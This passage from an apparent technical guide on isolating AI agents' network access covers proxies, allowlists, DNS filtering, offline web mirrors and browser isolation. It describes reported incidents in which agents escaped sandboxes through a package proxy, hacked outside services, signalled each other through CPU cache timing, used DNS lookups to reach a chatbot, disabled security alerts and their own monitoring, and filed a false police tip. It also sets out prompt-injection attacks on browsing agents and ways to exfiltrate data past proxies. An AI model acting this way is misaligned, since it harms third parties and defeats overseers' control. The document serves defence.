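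*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), an open-source system that runs each job in its own Firecracker micro-VM, removes the network card altogether. The micro-VM connects to its host only through vsock, a direct channel between the two. One vsock port carries commands in, another delivers the start-up settings, and a third takes outgoing requests to the proxy. *Airlock* (2026) has a similar design. The agent's machine has no network device that it can use independently, and the system logs each new HTTPS connection before it opens.

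In all these designs, if the proxy crashes, the sandbox loses network access and cannot fall back on a direct connection. The designs also all assume, as *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for agents' outside actions, states explicitly, that the supervised channels are the only ones. Remote tools can break this assumption. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that some connectors run on OpenAI's service, not in the developer's environment. Their traffic doesn't pass through the sandbox's proxy, so they need their own limits.

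### One connection, step by step

If the agent in the example job runs `npm install` inside Tracekit Box, npm requests a tunnel to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A forwarder in the micro-VM passes the request over vsock to the proxy on the host.

The proxy first checks the requested host name against the allowlist of hosts the sandbox may contact. An entry with only a host name permits encrypted web traffic on port 443 and unencrypted traffic on port 80. Any other port needs an explicit entry.

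Next, the proxy looks up the name's IP address on the host. Regardless of the allowlist, it refuses private network addresses, the host's own addresses and those of cloud metadata services, where a cloud machine can fetch its settings and often temporary credentials. Without this check, the owner of an allowlisted name could point it at a private address, giving the sandbox access to a company's internal systems. Many cloud machines have a public address that does not appear on any of their network interfaces, so the proxy can't recognise it as the host's own unless the operator adds it.

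The proxy then queries the signer, a separate program on the host that applies its own policy and signs a record of the decision. The record is signed before the connection opens, so a crash cannot leave an unrecorded connection. If the signer does not respond, the proxy refuses the request.

If the signer approves, the proxy connects to the address it has just checked, without looking up the name again. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's name server returns a harmless address for the check and then a private one for the connection.

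Finally, the proxy checks the ClientHello, the message that starts npm's encrypted connection. This message normally contains the server's name in readable form. The proxy requires exactly one name, which must match the host that npm originally requested. Otherwise a program could request the registry and then ask a server that hosts several sites for a different site. The proxy also refuses a ClientHello that encrypts the name. It forwards none of the tunnel's traffic until this check passes.

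This stops one kind of domain fronting, a technique for hiding a connection's real destination behind an allowed name. Another kind can still work, because large content networks serve many sites from the same machines, and some choose the site from a host name inside the encrypted request. A program could put the allowed name in the ClientHello and another name in the request. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to catch this, and Tracekit Box does that by default only for hosts assigned one of the user's credentials.

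Tracekit Box passed all 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks on a real host. In the network checks, the micro-VM's only network interface was its internal loopback. Requests to an unlisted host and to a cloud metadata address failed, while a Python package installed normally from a listed host. The checks were scripted, and Ghosh has not yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape. Fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input, found nine faults, six of them in the proxy, including two gaps in the blocking of forbidden addresses. Ghosh fixed all nine, but a new release could introduce similar mistakes.

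### Name lookups

A program normally finds a host's address by asking a resolver, a server that answers queries in the domain name system (DNS). If the resolver does not know the address for `a1b2c3.attacker.example`, it passes the query on until it reaches the name server for `attacker.example`, whose owner can read the `a1b2c3`. A script could send out a key this way, as a series of lookups, without opening a connection to the attacker. A firewall that blocks web traffic but allows DNS does not block this route. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had used this method to reach an outside chatbot.

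The simplest remedy is to allow no DNS in the sandbox. A tool that uses a proxy sends it the host name, so the tool does not need to look up the address. Tracekit Box cannot send DNS queries because it has no network interface. Docker Sandboxes blocks them along with all other traffic over UDP, the protocol that most DNS queries use.

The proxy's own lookups can leak data in the same way, so Tracekit Box checks the allowlist before it resolves a name. The proxy looks up an unlisted name only after the signer and a person have both allowed it.

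Some programs inside a sandbox need ordinary DNS. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* restricts them to the cluster's own resolver, which prevents direct contact with an attacker's name server. But an ordinary resolver still forwards queries for unfamiliar names, so it also needs an allowlist and should reject any name not on it.

Firewall rules based only on IP addresses avoid DNS lookups, but they are hard to maintain because outside services change their addresses, and imprecise because one address can serve many sites. Sandlock resolves each listed name once when the sandbox starts and keeps the result. This prevents DNS rebinding but rules out wildcard entries such as `*.example.com`, and a long session could lose access if a service's address changes.

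### Docker Sandboxes, Codex and Claude Code

Docker Sandboxes has the strictest fixed rules of the three products. It blocks web traffic unless a rule allows the destination. According to Docker's documentation, it also blocks direct TCP and UDP connections, private addresses, the host's network and traffic between sandboxes, and no policy setting can allow any of these.

On a developer's own computer, Codex starts with the network off and asks for approval when a command needs access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a proxy with domain rules, but it is a separate feature and is off by default. If the developer turns on the network but not the proxy, commands have unrestricted access to the internet, which a developer could easily miss when changing one setting to install a package.

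With the proxy on, Codex blocks any outside host the developer has not allowed, and deny rules override allow rules. It also blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, even those on the allowlist. OpenAI calls its protection against DNS rebinding "best-effort" because Codex does not tie the connection to the address it has checked. OpenAI advises users who expect hostile name servers to enforce limits at a lower layer as well.

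Once the user turns it on, Claude Code's sandbox allows no hosts at first. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code asks the user for approval, although an organisation can have it refuse instead. The built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the host name the program supplies, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to use domain fronting to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Organisations that need stronger protection can connect their own proxy.

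### Setup with a network, work without one

The cloud version of Codex installs a project's dependencies with the network on and then starts the agent offline. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a more general version of this. Each sandbox has its own network policy, which the environment can replace while the sandbox is running. Setup runs under a broad policy, and the environment switches to a narrower one before the agent's first command. The call that makes the switch returns only when the new policy is in force, so the agent cannot start before then.

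The example job does not fit this division neatly, because the agent learns that it needs a new library only after it has started. It could add the library to the project's dependency list and stop. The controller would then run a second setup phase and restart the agent offline. But a malicious web page may have led the agent to choose that library, so the controller has to treat the list as untrusted and run the second setup phase with its own default-deny network.

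Install scripts are a further problem because npm normally runs them while the network is still on. The controller can download packages through npm with scripts disabled, close the network, and then run the scripts. Some packages will then fail because their scripts download more files. The developer has to either make an exception for those packages or use a different library.

### Host names or whole requests

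A proxy can identify the host a program contacts, and roughly how much data it sends, without decrypting the traffic. It has to decrypt the traffic to distinguish one GitHub repository from another. To allow this, the developer configures the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity). The proxy then impersonates the website, reads the request and forwards it over a second encrypted connection.

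Rules can now cover the path, which identifies a page or repository, and the method, which indicates the type of request. GET normally fetches something, while POST and PUT usually submit data. *Avalon-M1* checks every request against an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, and refuses any request that no rule covers.

Decrypting traffic at the proxy breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site. It also means the proxy handles passwords and private code in readable form, which makes a flaw in it more serious. Winninger therefore leaves traffic encrypted and accepts coarser rules, and Wang and Zheng make decryption optional in Sandlock.

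By default, Tracekit Box decrypts traffic only for hosts where it has to add a credential, and its certificate authority is valid only for those hosts. The user can also have it read traffic to every allowed host. Checking host names is probably enough for a site that only serves files and whose owner the developer trusts, but it is not enough for a site where an attacker can open an account.

### An allowlist for the example job

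A first attempt at an allowlist might include every host in this table. The third column gives the reason to hesitate over each one.

| Host | Purpose | What a rule on the name alone also allows | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | download the new library | publishing a package with stolen files in it | GET requests only |
| the library's documentation site | read the migration guide | sending data to the site's owner inside a page address | fetch the guide in a separate stage |
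| `github.com` and `api.github.com` | upload the fix and open the pull request | uploading files to anyone's repository | upload from outside the sandbox |
| the model provider's API | run the agent | sending files to another customer's account | keep the harness outside the sandbox |

The npm registry accepts new packages at the same host name it serves downloads from, so a malicious script carrying an attacker's npm token could publish the project's source code as a package. Allowing only GET requests prevents this. Installation still works, but the security audit that npm runs afterward is blocked.

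Downloads can still leak a little information. npm publishes download counts, so a script could signal an attacker by fetching one of several packages whose counts the attacker watches. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and its small capacity makes it a poor way to steal source code.

A GET-only rule gives much less protection with the documentation site, because the site's owner may be the attacker. A request for `/guide?x=a1b2c3` is an ordinary GET request, but it delivers `a1b2c3` to the owner. A rule that permits only the guide's exact address lets little data out this way. Fetching the page outside the sandbox and passing in the text is safer still.

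GitHub is a risky entry on an allowlist because anyone can have an account there. *Aegis OS* gives the example of an agent whose valid token for `api.github.com` lets it copy private code into a public gist, a page for sharing snippets. A rule that allows the whole domain would not block this, but path rules could restrict the agent to one repository. The agent can also work without any connection to GitHub. Terok, the environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built, gives it a local stand-in for the remote repository, from which the user forwards approved work.

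The sandbox needs access to the model provider's API only if the harness runs inside it, as in Docker Sandboxes. *Kairos* treats this connection as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with an attacker. That seems reasonable, but an attacker who is also a customer of the provider would not need its help. A script could send the project's files to the provider with the attacker's API key, and they would arrive in the attacker's account. A proxy that adds the developer's key itself and rejects any other would close this route.

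After these changes, the code sandbox needs only one host and one method. The developer still has to write the entry carefully, because in many pattern languages `github.com` also matches `github.com.attacker.example` unless the pattern marks where the name ends. Wildcard rules also differ between products. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, while a plain host name matches only that host.

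### Hosts that fetch pages for others

Some websites, such as translation services and link previewers, retrieve other pages for their users. If one of them is on the allowlist, a program in the sandbox can make it fetch an attacker's URL that contains stolen data. The proxy detects only a request to an allowed host. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which analyzes agents that coordinated on a public wiki, says a host allowlist is "not a target control" in such a case.

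Package services can behave the same way. The Go programming language has a public module proxy that downloads code from whatever host the module's name specifies. Ghosh warns that an agent could use the proxy to relay workspace data to a domain of its choice, and sees no remedy except a shorter allowlist. Allowing only GET requests does not help, because the request is an ordinary download.

A read-only mirror, which is a private copy of selected packages, removes this route if it serves only packages it already holds. Many mirrors also fetch missing packages on demand, which means they can relay data just as the public service can. The operator has to turn this feature off or limit it to approved packages.

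### Separate stages for untrusted text and network access

Network rules determine what the sandbox can contact, but not whether the content of a permitted request is appropriate. One answer is to split the work into separately confined stages. Sandlock does this with a pipeline in which each command has its own file and network rules and passes its output to the next. In Wang and Zheng's example, one command can read a private file, but the command that processes its contents cannot access the file's folder.

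In the reading stage for the migration guide, a model with no project files or network access would extract the new function names from the downloaded page and pass them to the coding agent. If that model followed hidden instructions in the guide, it would have no code to steal and no network connection for sending data out.

The first stage's output still influences the next stage. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock limits what each stage can access but not what it writes to the pipe. An attacker who controls the extracting model could add "now upload the project" to its list of function names, and the coding agent might follow the instruction.

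*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, limits what untrusted text can pass to an agent by fixing the possible answers in advance. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, without reading them itself. A separate program fetches the page and gives it to a new model with no files and no network. The program asks the model whether the report describes a certain kind of fault, and accepts only one of three fixed words as the reply. An attacker who controls the page can therefore influence only which of the three words reaches the agent. Each call conveys at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6), provided that its timing and any failures reveal nothing more.

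Three words are too few to convey a migration guide. The program could instead accept pairs of old and new function names and reject any new name that the library does not contain. A malicious guide could still cause a wrong substitution, which the tests might catch, but it could not pass free-form instructions to the coding agent. The separation also fails if the agent can open the page itself, or if another stage passes it the full text. Strangers also wrote the library's source code and comments, which the agent may well read while it works.

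### Requests for hosts outside the allowlist

An agent will eventually request a host that nobody foresaw. The proxy can refuse at once or hold the connection while a person decides. Tracekit Box holds an unlisted connection for up to two minutes. Only someone on the host machine can approve it, and the proxy records the answer before it takes effect. To keep a faulty or hostile program from flooding that person with requests, Tracekit Box holds at most 16 requests at a time and opens at most 30 a minute.

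Approval of network connections has to happen where the agent cannot reach it. Ghosh warns that an orchestrator, a program on the host that starts and manages agents, can approve its own connections if it has shell access and runs under the same user account as Tracekit Box. Terok shows its approval requests as desktop notifications, outside the container, and keeps a separate list of allowed hosts for each task.

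These prompts are likely to cause the same fatigue as permission prompts for commands. They also show the host's name but usually not the data the program would send there. Waiting for approval makes sense if a developer is at the computer and new hosts are rare. For unattended jobs, the proxy should refuse the connection, and the developer can review the refusals later.

A refusal should be quick and clear. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns an error with the reason, so that tools fail instead of hanging. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* concludes that a response emptied without notice wastes more of an agent's time than an explicit refusal.

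*Avalon-M1* also has an audit mode, in which the proxy logs the requests it would have refused but lets them through. This is a convenient way to draw up an allowlist for an unfamiliar project. The policy does not protect the sandbox in this mode, so the sandbox should contain no real secrets. The developer should also check every host in the log before adding it, because the log would also include a malicious package's server.

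### What the restrictions cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how tighter security affects coding agents. Twelve models, each in a coding harness, attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Most failed runs ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and few stopped early.

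It would be wrong to attribute all this to the network. The strictest policy combined an allowlist with a mostly read-only file system and tighter limits on privileges. A milder policy took away only the agent's administrator rights, and the full results for two models suggest that this did most of the damage to success rates:

| Model and harness | Success with no limits | Success without administrator rights | Success under the strictest policy |
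|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

The average cost of running Grok through all the tasks rose from $46 to $82 without administrator rights and to $123 under the strictest policy. With only three runs per task, small differences could be due to chance.

The agents also had to discover the restrictions from error messages, because Davidovich and colleagues did not tell them about the policy. An agent that knew from the start which hosts it could reach would probably waste less effort, but they did not test this. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbade. A team that adopts an allowlist should expect a few such tasks and decide in advance who may grant an exception.

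### Testing that a refusal holds

A sandbox can fail to enforce a correct policy file, for instance because a proxy setting is off. The only way to find out is to try forbidden connections from inside the sandbox. The `codex sandbox` command lets users do this by running any program under Codex's sandbox.

*RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that use computers, runs such a check before the agent starts. It confirms that the model provider is reachable and that a direct connection to a forbidden host fails. The run begins only if both are true. The forbidden host has to be online during the check, because otherwise the connection would fail even without a working rule.

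For the example job, a useful set of tests would be:

- Download a package from the npm registry, which should succeed.
- Send a POST request to the registry, which the proxy should refuse.
- Request an unlisted host through the proxy, and again with the proxy settings removed.
- Connect to a public numerical address without using a name.
- Request a private address and the cloud metadata address.
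- Ask for the registry but put another server name in the ClientHello.

The tests should run under the same user account and policy as the agent. If the policy changes after setup, they need to run after the change, and one should try to reuse a connection opened before it. Anyone who edits the allowlist or updates the sandbox software should repeat the tests.

Name lookups need a different test, because an error inside the sandbox does not prove that the query stayed there. A resolver may forward the query outside and then block the answer. The tester should look up a random name under a domain whose name server they control, then check that server's log. If the name appears there, data can leave the sandbox through DNS, even if the program received an error.

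## Replacing the live internet with mirrors, cached pages and closed test environments

Even a short allowlist leaves the sandbox with a live connection. The alternative is to copy what the agent needs into the sandbox first, then close the connection. For one repository, a folder of downloaded packages may be enough. OpenAI has done this with a large collection of web pages, because it trains models to search and browse but no longer lets its most advanced ones practise on real sites.

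### Copies and simulations

Different parts of the internet need different substitutes:

| Substitute | What it stores | How it answers the agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | selected packages and versions | like the public registry, from local files | later releases, including security fixes |
| Recorded search results | past queries and their results | repeats the result when the same query comes up | any query in different words |
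| Indexed web pages | text, images and scripts from each page | a local search tool finds pages and a local server delivers them | later changes, most pages behind a login, anything the site's own server computes |
| Simulated service | working software with invented accounts | responds to clicks, forms and uploads | the real service's data and quirks |

A package mirror is the easiest to set up. In the example job, the developer downloads the project's dependencies to a local server, along with any other libraries the agent is likely to need, and configures npm to use that server. Because the mirror has nothing newer than its last update, it may lack a recent security fix. It also excludes malicious versions published since then, which protects the agent if the registry removes them before the next update.

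Recorded search results let testers repeat a test under identical conditions, but an agent rarely words a query the same way twice. An index of saved pages can handle new wordings. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) saves the pages, and an indexing program records which words appear on each page. When the agent searches, a local tool looks up the words in the query and returns a list of matching pages. If the agent opens one, a local server sends the saved copy to its browser. If the agent requests a page outside the collection, the server returns an error.

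The migration guide in the example job would work well as a saved page because it is public text. A page that responds to input would work poorly, because although its own scripts can run, features such as a search box or shopping basket usually depend on the site's server, which the collection does not include. A crawler could save pages behind a login by using somebody's account, but the collection would then contain that person's private data.

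An agent that practises filling in forms or placing orders needs a simulated service. The developer installs real web software locally, such as an online shop or a forum, fills it with invented accounts and restores it after each run. WebArena, a research benchmark of working replica websites, is built this way. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) mentions WebArena as a precedent for OpenAI's offline training. A simulation can differ from the real service in ways nobody notices, so code that works with a simulated payment service still needs a test against the real one, outside the agent's sandbox.

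An agent working offline is still exposed to prompt injection, because a saved page keeps any hidden instructions from the original. Working offline mainly removes outside communication, which Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists alongside access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, but the agent can still send data out through a pull request.

The substitute also has to fail closed, so that the agent can't reach the live site if the copy breaks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which an unreleased Anthropic model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form. If the test environment had had no live connection, the worst outcome would have been a failed test.

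### July 2026: a shared package service

A package mirror is itself software that an agent can attack. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), by the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Green, uses published accounts to describe how this happened at OpenAI. The agents' only permitted way out of their test environment was a package-registry proxy, which had flaws that were unknown at the time. By late May, agents had used these flaws to reach the internet, and they soon began leaving messages for each other on the proxy. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

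No defender can rule out unknown flaws, but OpenAI also missed several chances to limit the damage. According to Green, an internal team saw an agent posting messages on the proxy in late May and did nothing. The company acted on 4–5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy, but it rebuilt the proxy without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on a research cluster (a large group of connected computers).

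OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, so containing them depended more on the sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. The company removed potentially vulnerable shared services, required stronger sandboxes for model-written code, and redesigned the network so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the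 internet or other internal networks.

A developer setting up a mirror can apply the same idea on a small scale by giving each job its own read-only copy with no internet connection. Agents then can't use the mirror to get out of the sandbox or exchange messages.

### Isolation that existed only in the instructions

In some other evaluations, the models could reach the internet without breaking through anything, because a configuration mistake had left the connection open. OpenAI reports that it heard of this problem on 29 July from Irregular, an outside company testing its models. The models had been told that they had no internet access and asked to find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated environment. In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, so work on the exercise could reach somebody's actual website.

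Anthropic disclosed a similar failure the next day. Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not block its access to the internet, and can make that access more dangerous. If the sandbox fails and the model reaches a real company's website, it may recognise the site and decline to attack it, but it has less reason to hold back if it has been told that every target is fictional.

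A connection test before each run, like the one in *RecreationWorld*, would catch such a mistake. Giving fictional targets names ending in `.test` also helps. That ending is reserved for testing and no public website can use it, so a mistake in the network settings would not lead the agent to attack a real site.

### Anthropic's October limits

Anthropic later found problems in ordinary web tasks too, where models were meant to have live internet access. In July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police said their system had flagged the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it. They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it.

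*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. The limits will stay until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

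Anthropic also tested new detection and blocking tools on the cases it had found, and the tools blocked every one. This is weak evidence about future cases, because the engineers already knew what the tools had to catch. The company is also removing or fixing training environments that reward a model for getting around a tool's restrictions. That could matter more in the long run, since a model trained in such an environment learns to treat restrictions as part of the problem to solve.

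### 20 September: a lookup service outside the filter

OpenAI had already moved this kind of training offline when another model reached the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes the task, which was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool returned nothing useful, and the sandbox blocked the model's attempts to contact search engines directly. But the environment's DNS resolver still forwarded queries to the outside, and the model used it to question a public chatbot.

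The missing control was a filter on name lookups. The incident also shows that gaps in an offline collection can affect security, because an agent that can't find an answer may look for another way to get it. Designers should check that the stored pages are sufficient for the task, or accept "not available" as a result.

OpenAI's monitoring worked quickly at first. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* gives the times, based on OpenAI's incident report:

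- Less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, the monitoring system sent a top-priority alert.
- About three minutes later, a reviewer took up the alert.
- The model continued for nearly two and a half hours, until somebody stopped it by hand.

The system should have stopped the run automatically but did not. Staff were also slow to respond by OpenAI's standard. In August the company had said that staff should pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

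Pausing the run first and investigating afterwards would have been safer. This would end a real escape within minutes, though a false alarm would waste some computing time. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September propose an alert that can pause the affected run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and limited DNS to approved domains and query types. It paused its frontier training for 11 days and restarted on 1 October, but decided not to resume training that model.

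### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the setup under which training resumed. It covers research, not customer products, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. All frontier training and most evaluations now run offline.

OpenAI saved and indexed a broad set of web pages, which models use to practise searching and browsing. The models keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but they can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved for the task.

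Several layers separate a model's code from the real internet. The code runs in a restricted container inside a micro-VM. Firewalls restrict connections between machines, and identity controls determine which services each workload may use. Monitoring systems are supposed to stop a run when they detect dangerous activity. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI wants the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

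The research cluster still has some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to collect measurements, store logs and check the identity of users and programs. Without these services, researchers couldn't run or supervise the experiments. But each one is software that a model might be able to subvert, as happened with the package proxy in July.

The cache of saved pages needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking every service a model can reach during training, such as the internet cache. Like a package mirror, the program that serves the pages should not fetch missing ones on demand. Staff can instead add new pages from outside between runs.

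The rule was still in force in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also argues that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. The company has said it will allow broader access when its safeguards improve enough, but Diario TI notes that it has not specified the improvements. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether a later decision to reconnect the models is justified.

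### OpenAI's internal tests

OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure to look for weaknesses. The models included an upcoming version of GPT-6 Astra specialised in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the agents source code and configuration details, and set them the goals of reaching the internet, crossing internal security boundaries and passing messages between tasks meant to be separate. Constantin reports that the company used hundreds of billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) on the exercise.

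The agents found flaws at every level, and some escaped from virtual machines. On the outside connections, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network rules and told the vendors. It also sent fixes to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines.

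Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged signals through the timing of a shared processor, although they had no network connection and no common file they could write to. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and OpenAI now monitors for such signals. Running separate tasks on separate physical machines would remove this channel but would require considerably more hardware. A developer running one agent on one laptop has less reason to worry, because there is no second agent to receive a signal.

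Huxiu notes that in most of the cache tests, the agents had hints about the direction of the message or how to encode it. Some commentators objected that OpenAI had given the agents everything they needed. This is a fair objection to using the tests to judge how likely an unprompted attempt would be to succeed. But giving the attacker an advantage makes sense here, because the tests were meant to find weak points before a stronger model does.

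ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's overall conclusion that its agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity". This does not rule out routes that were hard to exploit, or whose use the monitors would have noticed. Detection is useful only if a person or an automated system then stops the run, and on 20 September that took hours.

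The monitoring also has to be out of the agents' reach. In early October, during internal programming work, one OpenAI agent turned off alerts to the security team and another removed its own monitoring module. OpenAI found that both took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. These agents were not in the offline training environment, but the same mistake there would undermine the claim that an escape could not stay hidden.

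OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. It has reserved computing power for continuous testing, and it now uses the results when deciding whether frontier training can go ahead.

### The cost of disconnecting

Before OpenAI announced the offline web, Steven Adler, a former researcher at the company, had questioned whether it was practical for OpenAI to cut its clusters off from the internet. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, he argued that research teams would virtually have to work inside the data centres, wherever those were. Adler called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefit would justify it, especially for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer also said that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change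 the environments.

OpenAI's solution was to let staff control experiments remotely while limiting the models to the offline web. This avoids most of the drawbacks Adler described, but it offers less protection than a completely isolated cluster because remote control and supervision require outside connections.

OpenAI said in August that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluations, though it acknowledges that the real web is useful for teaching browsing. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows how well models trained on saved pages will perform on the live web.

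Adler's concern about acting alone is a little weaker now that Anthropic has introduced its own limits. But Anthropic's October cutoff covers evaluations, so it is not evidence that competitors are accepting the same drawbacks in training.

The decision is much easier for most software teams because they don't have thousands of researchers changing the environment, and a coding job often needs only a known set of packages and some documentation. The main work is keeping the copies up to date.

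### What outsiders have checked

Some of the evidence about what escaped agents did comes from independent sources. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the research group Transluce found agents looking for weaknesses in data providers' sites during routine tasks. The Australian government separately disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. The Philadelphia police confirmed the false tip from their own records. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the July incident.

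Evidence about the new barriers comes mostly from OpenAI. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes. Anyone can inspect the patches to open-source projects, but these show only that OpenAI found real flaws and helped to repair them. OpenAI is the only source for the times from 20 September, the outcome of the internal tests and the claim that no easy hidden route remains. Anthropic is likewise the only source for its report that its new tools blocked every known case.

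An outside evaluator could test the most important of these claims without access to a live training run. OpenAI has already built isolated copies of its infrastructure for its own agents to attack. It could let an independent team try to escape from one with the monitors on, and publish how long each attempt took to detect and stop.

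## Isolating agents that operate a browser

A model in training can practise on saved pages, but an agent that checks a bill or books a train has to use the real web. An allowlist of hosts works well for a coding job but gives much less protection here. The agent may need a site nobody could name in advance, and a rule based on the host name alone can't distinguish reading a message on a webmail site from sending one.

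### Why a browser needs different limits

A person's everyday browser keeps them signed in to sites with cookies, short pieces of text that a site gives the browser at sign-in and the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as the user's own. An agent in the same browser can therefore read the user's mail without a password, just by opening the page.

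*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a real attack on OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, that relied on this. The user asked the agent to investigate a GitHub issue. The issue contained an attacker's instructions to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, and send it to a site the attacker controlled.

A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents code on a page from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading pages or cookies from another. A malicious page can't read the bank account open in the next tab, for example. But the policy restricts only the code on web pages, so an agent can still read one site and type what it found into another, as a person can.

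Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In their attack, the user visits a malicious page that displays a sensitive site in an embedded frame and asks the agent for a summary. Hidden text tells the agent to include the frame's contents and enter the summary in a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents the access the attack requires.

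The attack also requires the sensitive site to let other pages embed it and to have fairly loose cookie settings. It can run in the other direction too, with a malicious advert in a frame stealing from the page around it. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. The study is indeed better evidence of what these browsers let a misled agent do than of how often an attacker can mislead one.

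Whatever the agent reads also goes to the model provider, so an agent that reads part of an open mailbox sends that part to another company. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the provider's servers as a separate trust zone.

### Empty profiles and remote browsers

The simplest protection is to give the agent a browser with an empty profile, the folder that holds cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. The browser then has nothing in it to steal, and the agent is logged out of every site. Deleting the profile after each task also removes anything a malicious site stored there.

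Logged-out browsing is enough for comparing prices, reading documentation or checking a timetable. Logging out doesn't protect private details that the user typed into the request to the agent. On an office computer, a logged-out browser may also reach internal pages that are open to every machine on the office network, so it still needs a proxy that blocks private addresses.

An agent's browser can run on a remote machine while the user watches a live view. This protects the files on the user's own computer if an attacker exploits a flaw in the browser, which a separate local browser profile does not. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes this setup for the Gemini assistant, which by default browses inside micro-VMs in Google's cloud. When Gemini reaches a sign-in page, it gives control of the live browser to the user, who signs in and then returns control. On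 some sites, Google's password manager can fill in the login without showing the password to the model.

This keeps the password secret, but the browser now holds a cookie that gives the same access to the account. Gemini's remote browser can save logins between tasks until the user clears them in the settings. After enough errands, it could hold nearly as many as the user's own browser. Clearing them after each errand avoids this, at the price of signing in again. (How long such access should last is a matter of token lifetimes, which the next section covers.)

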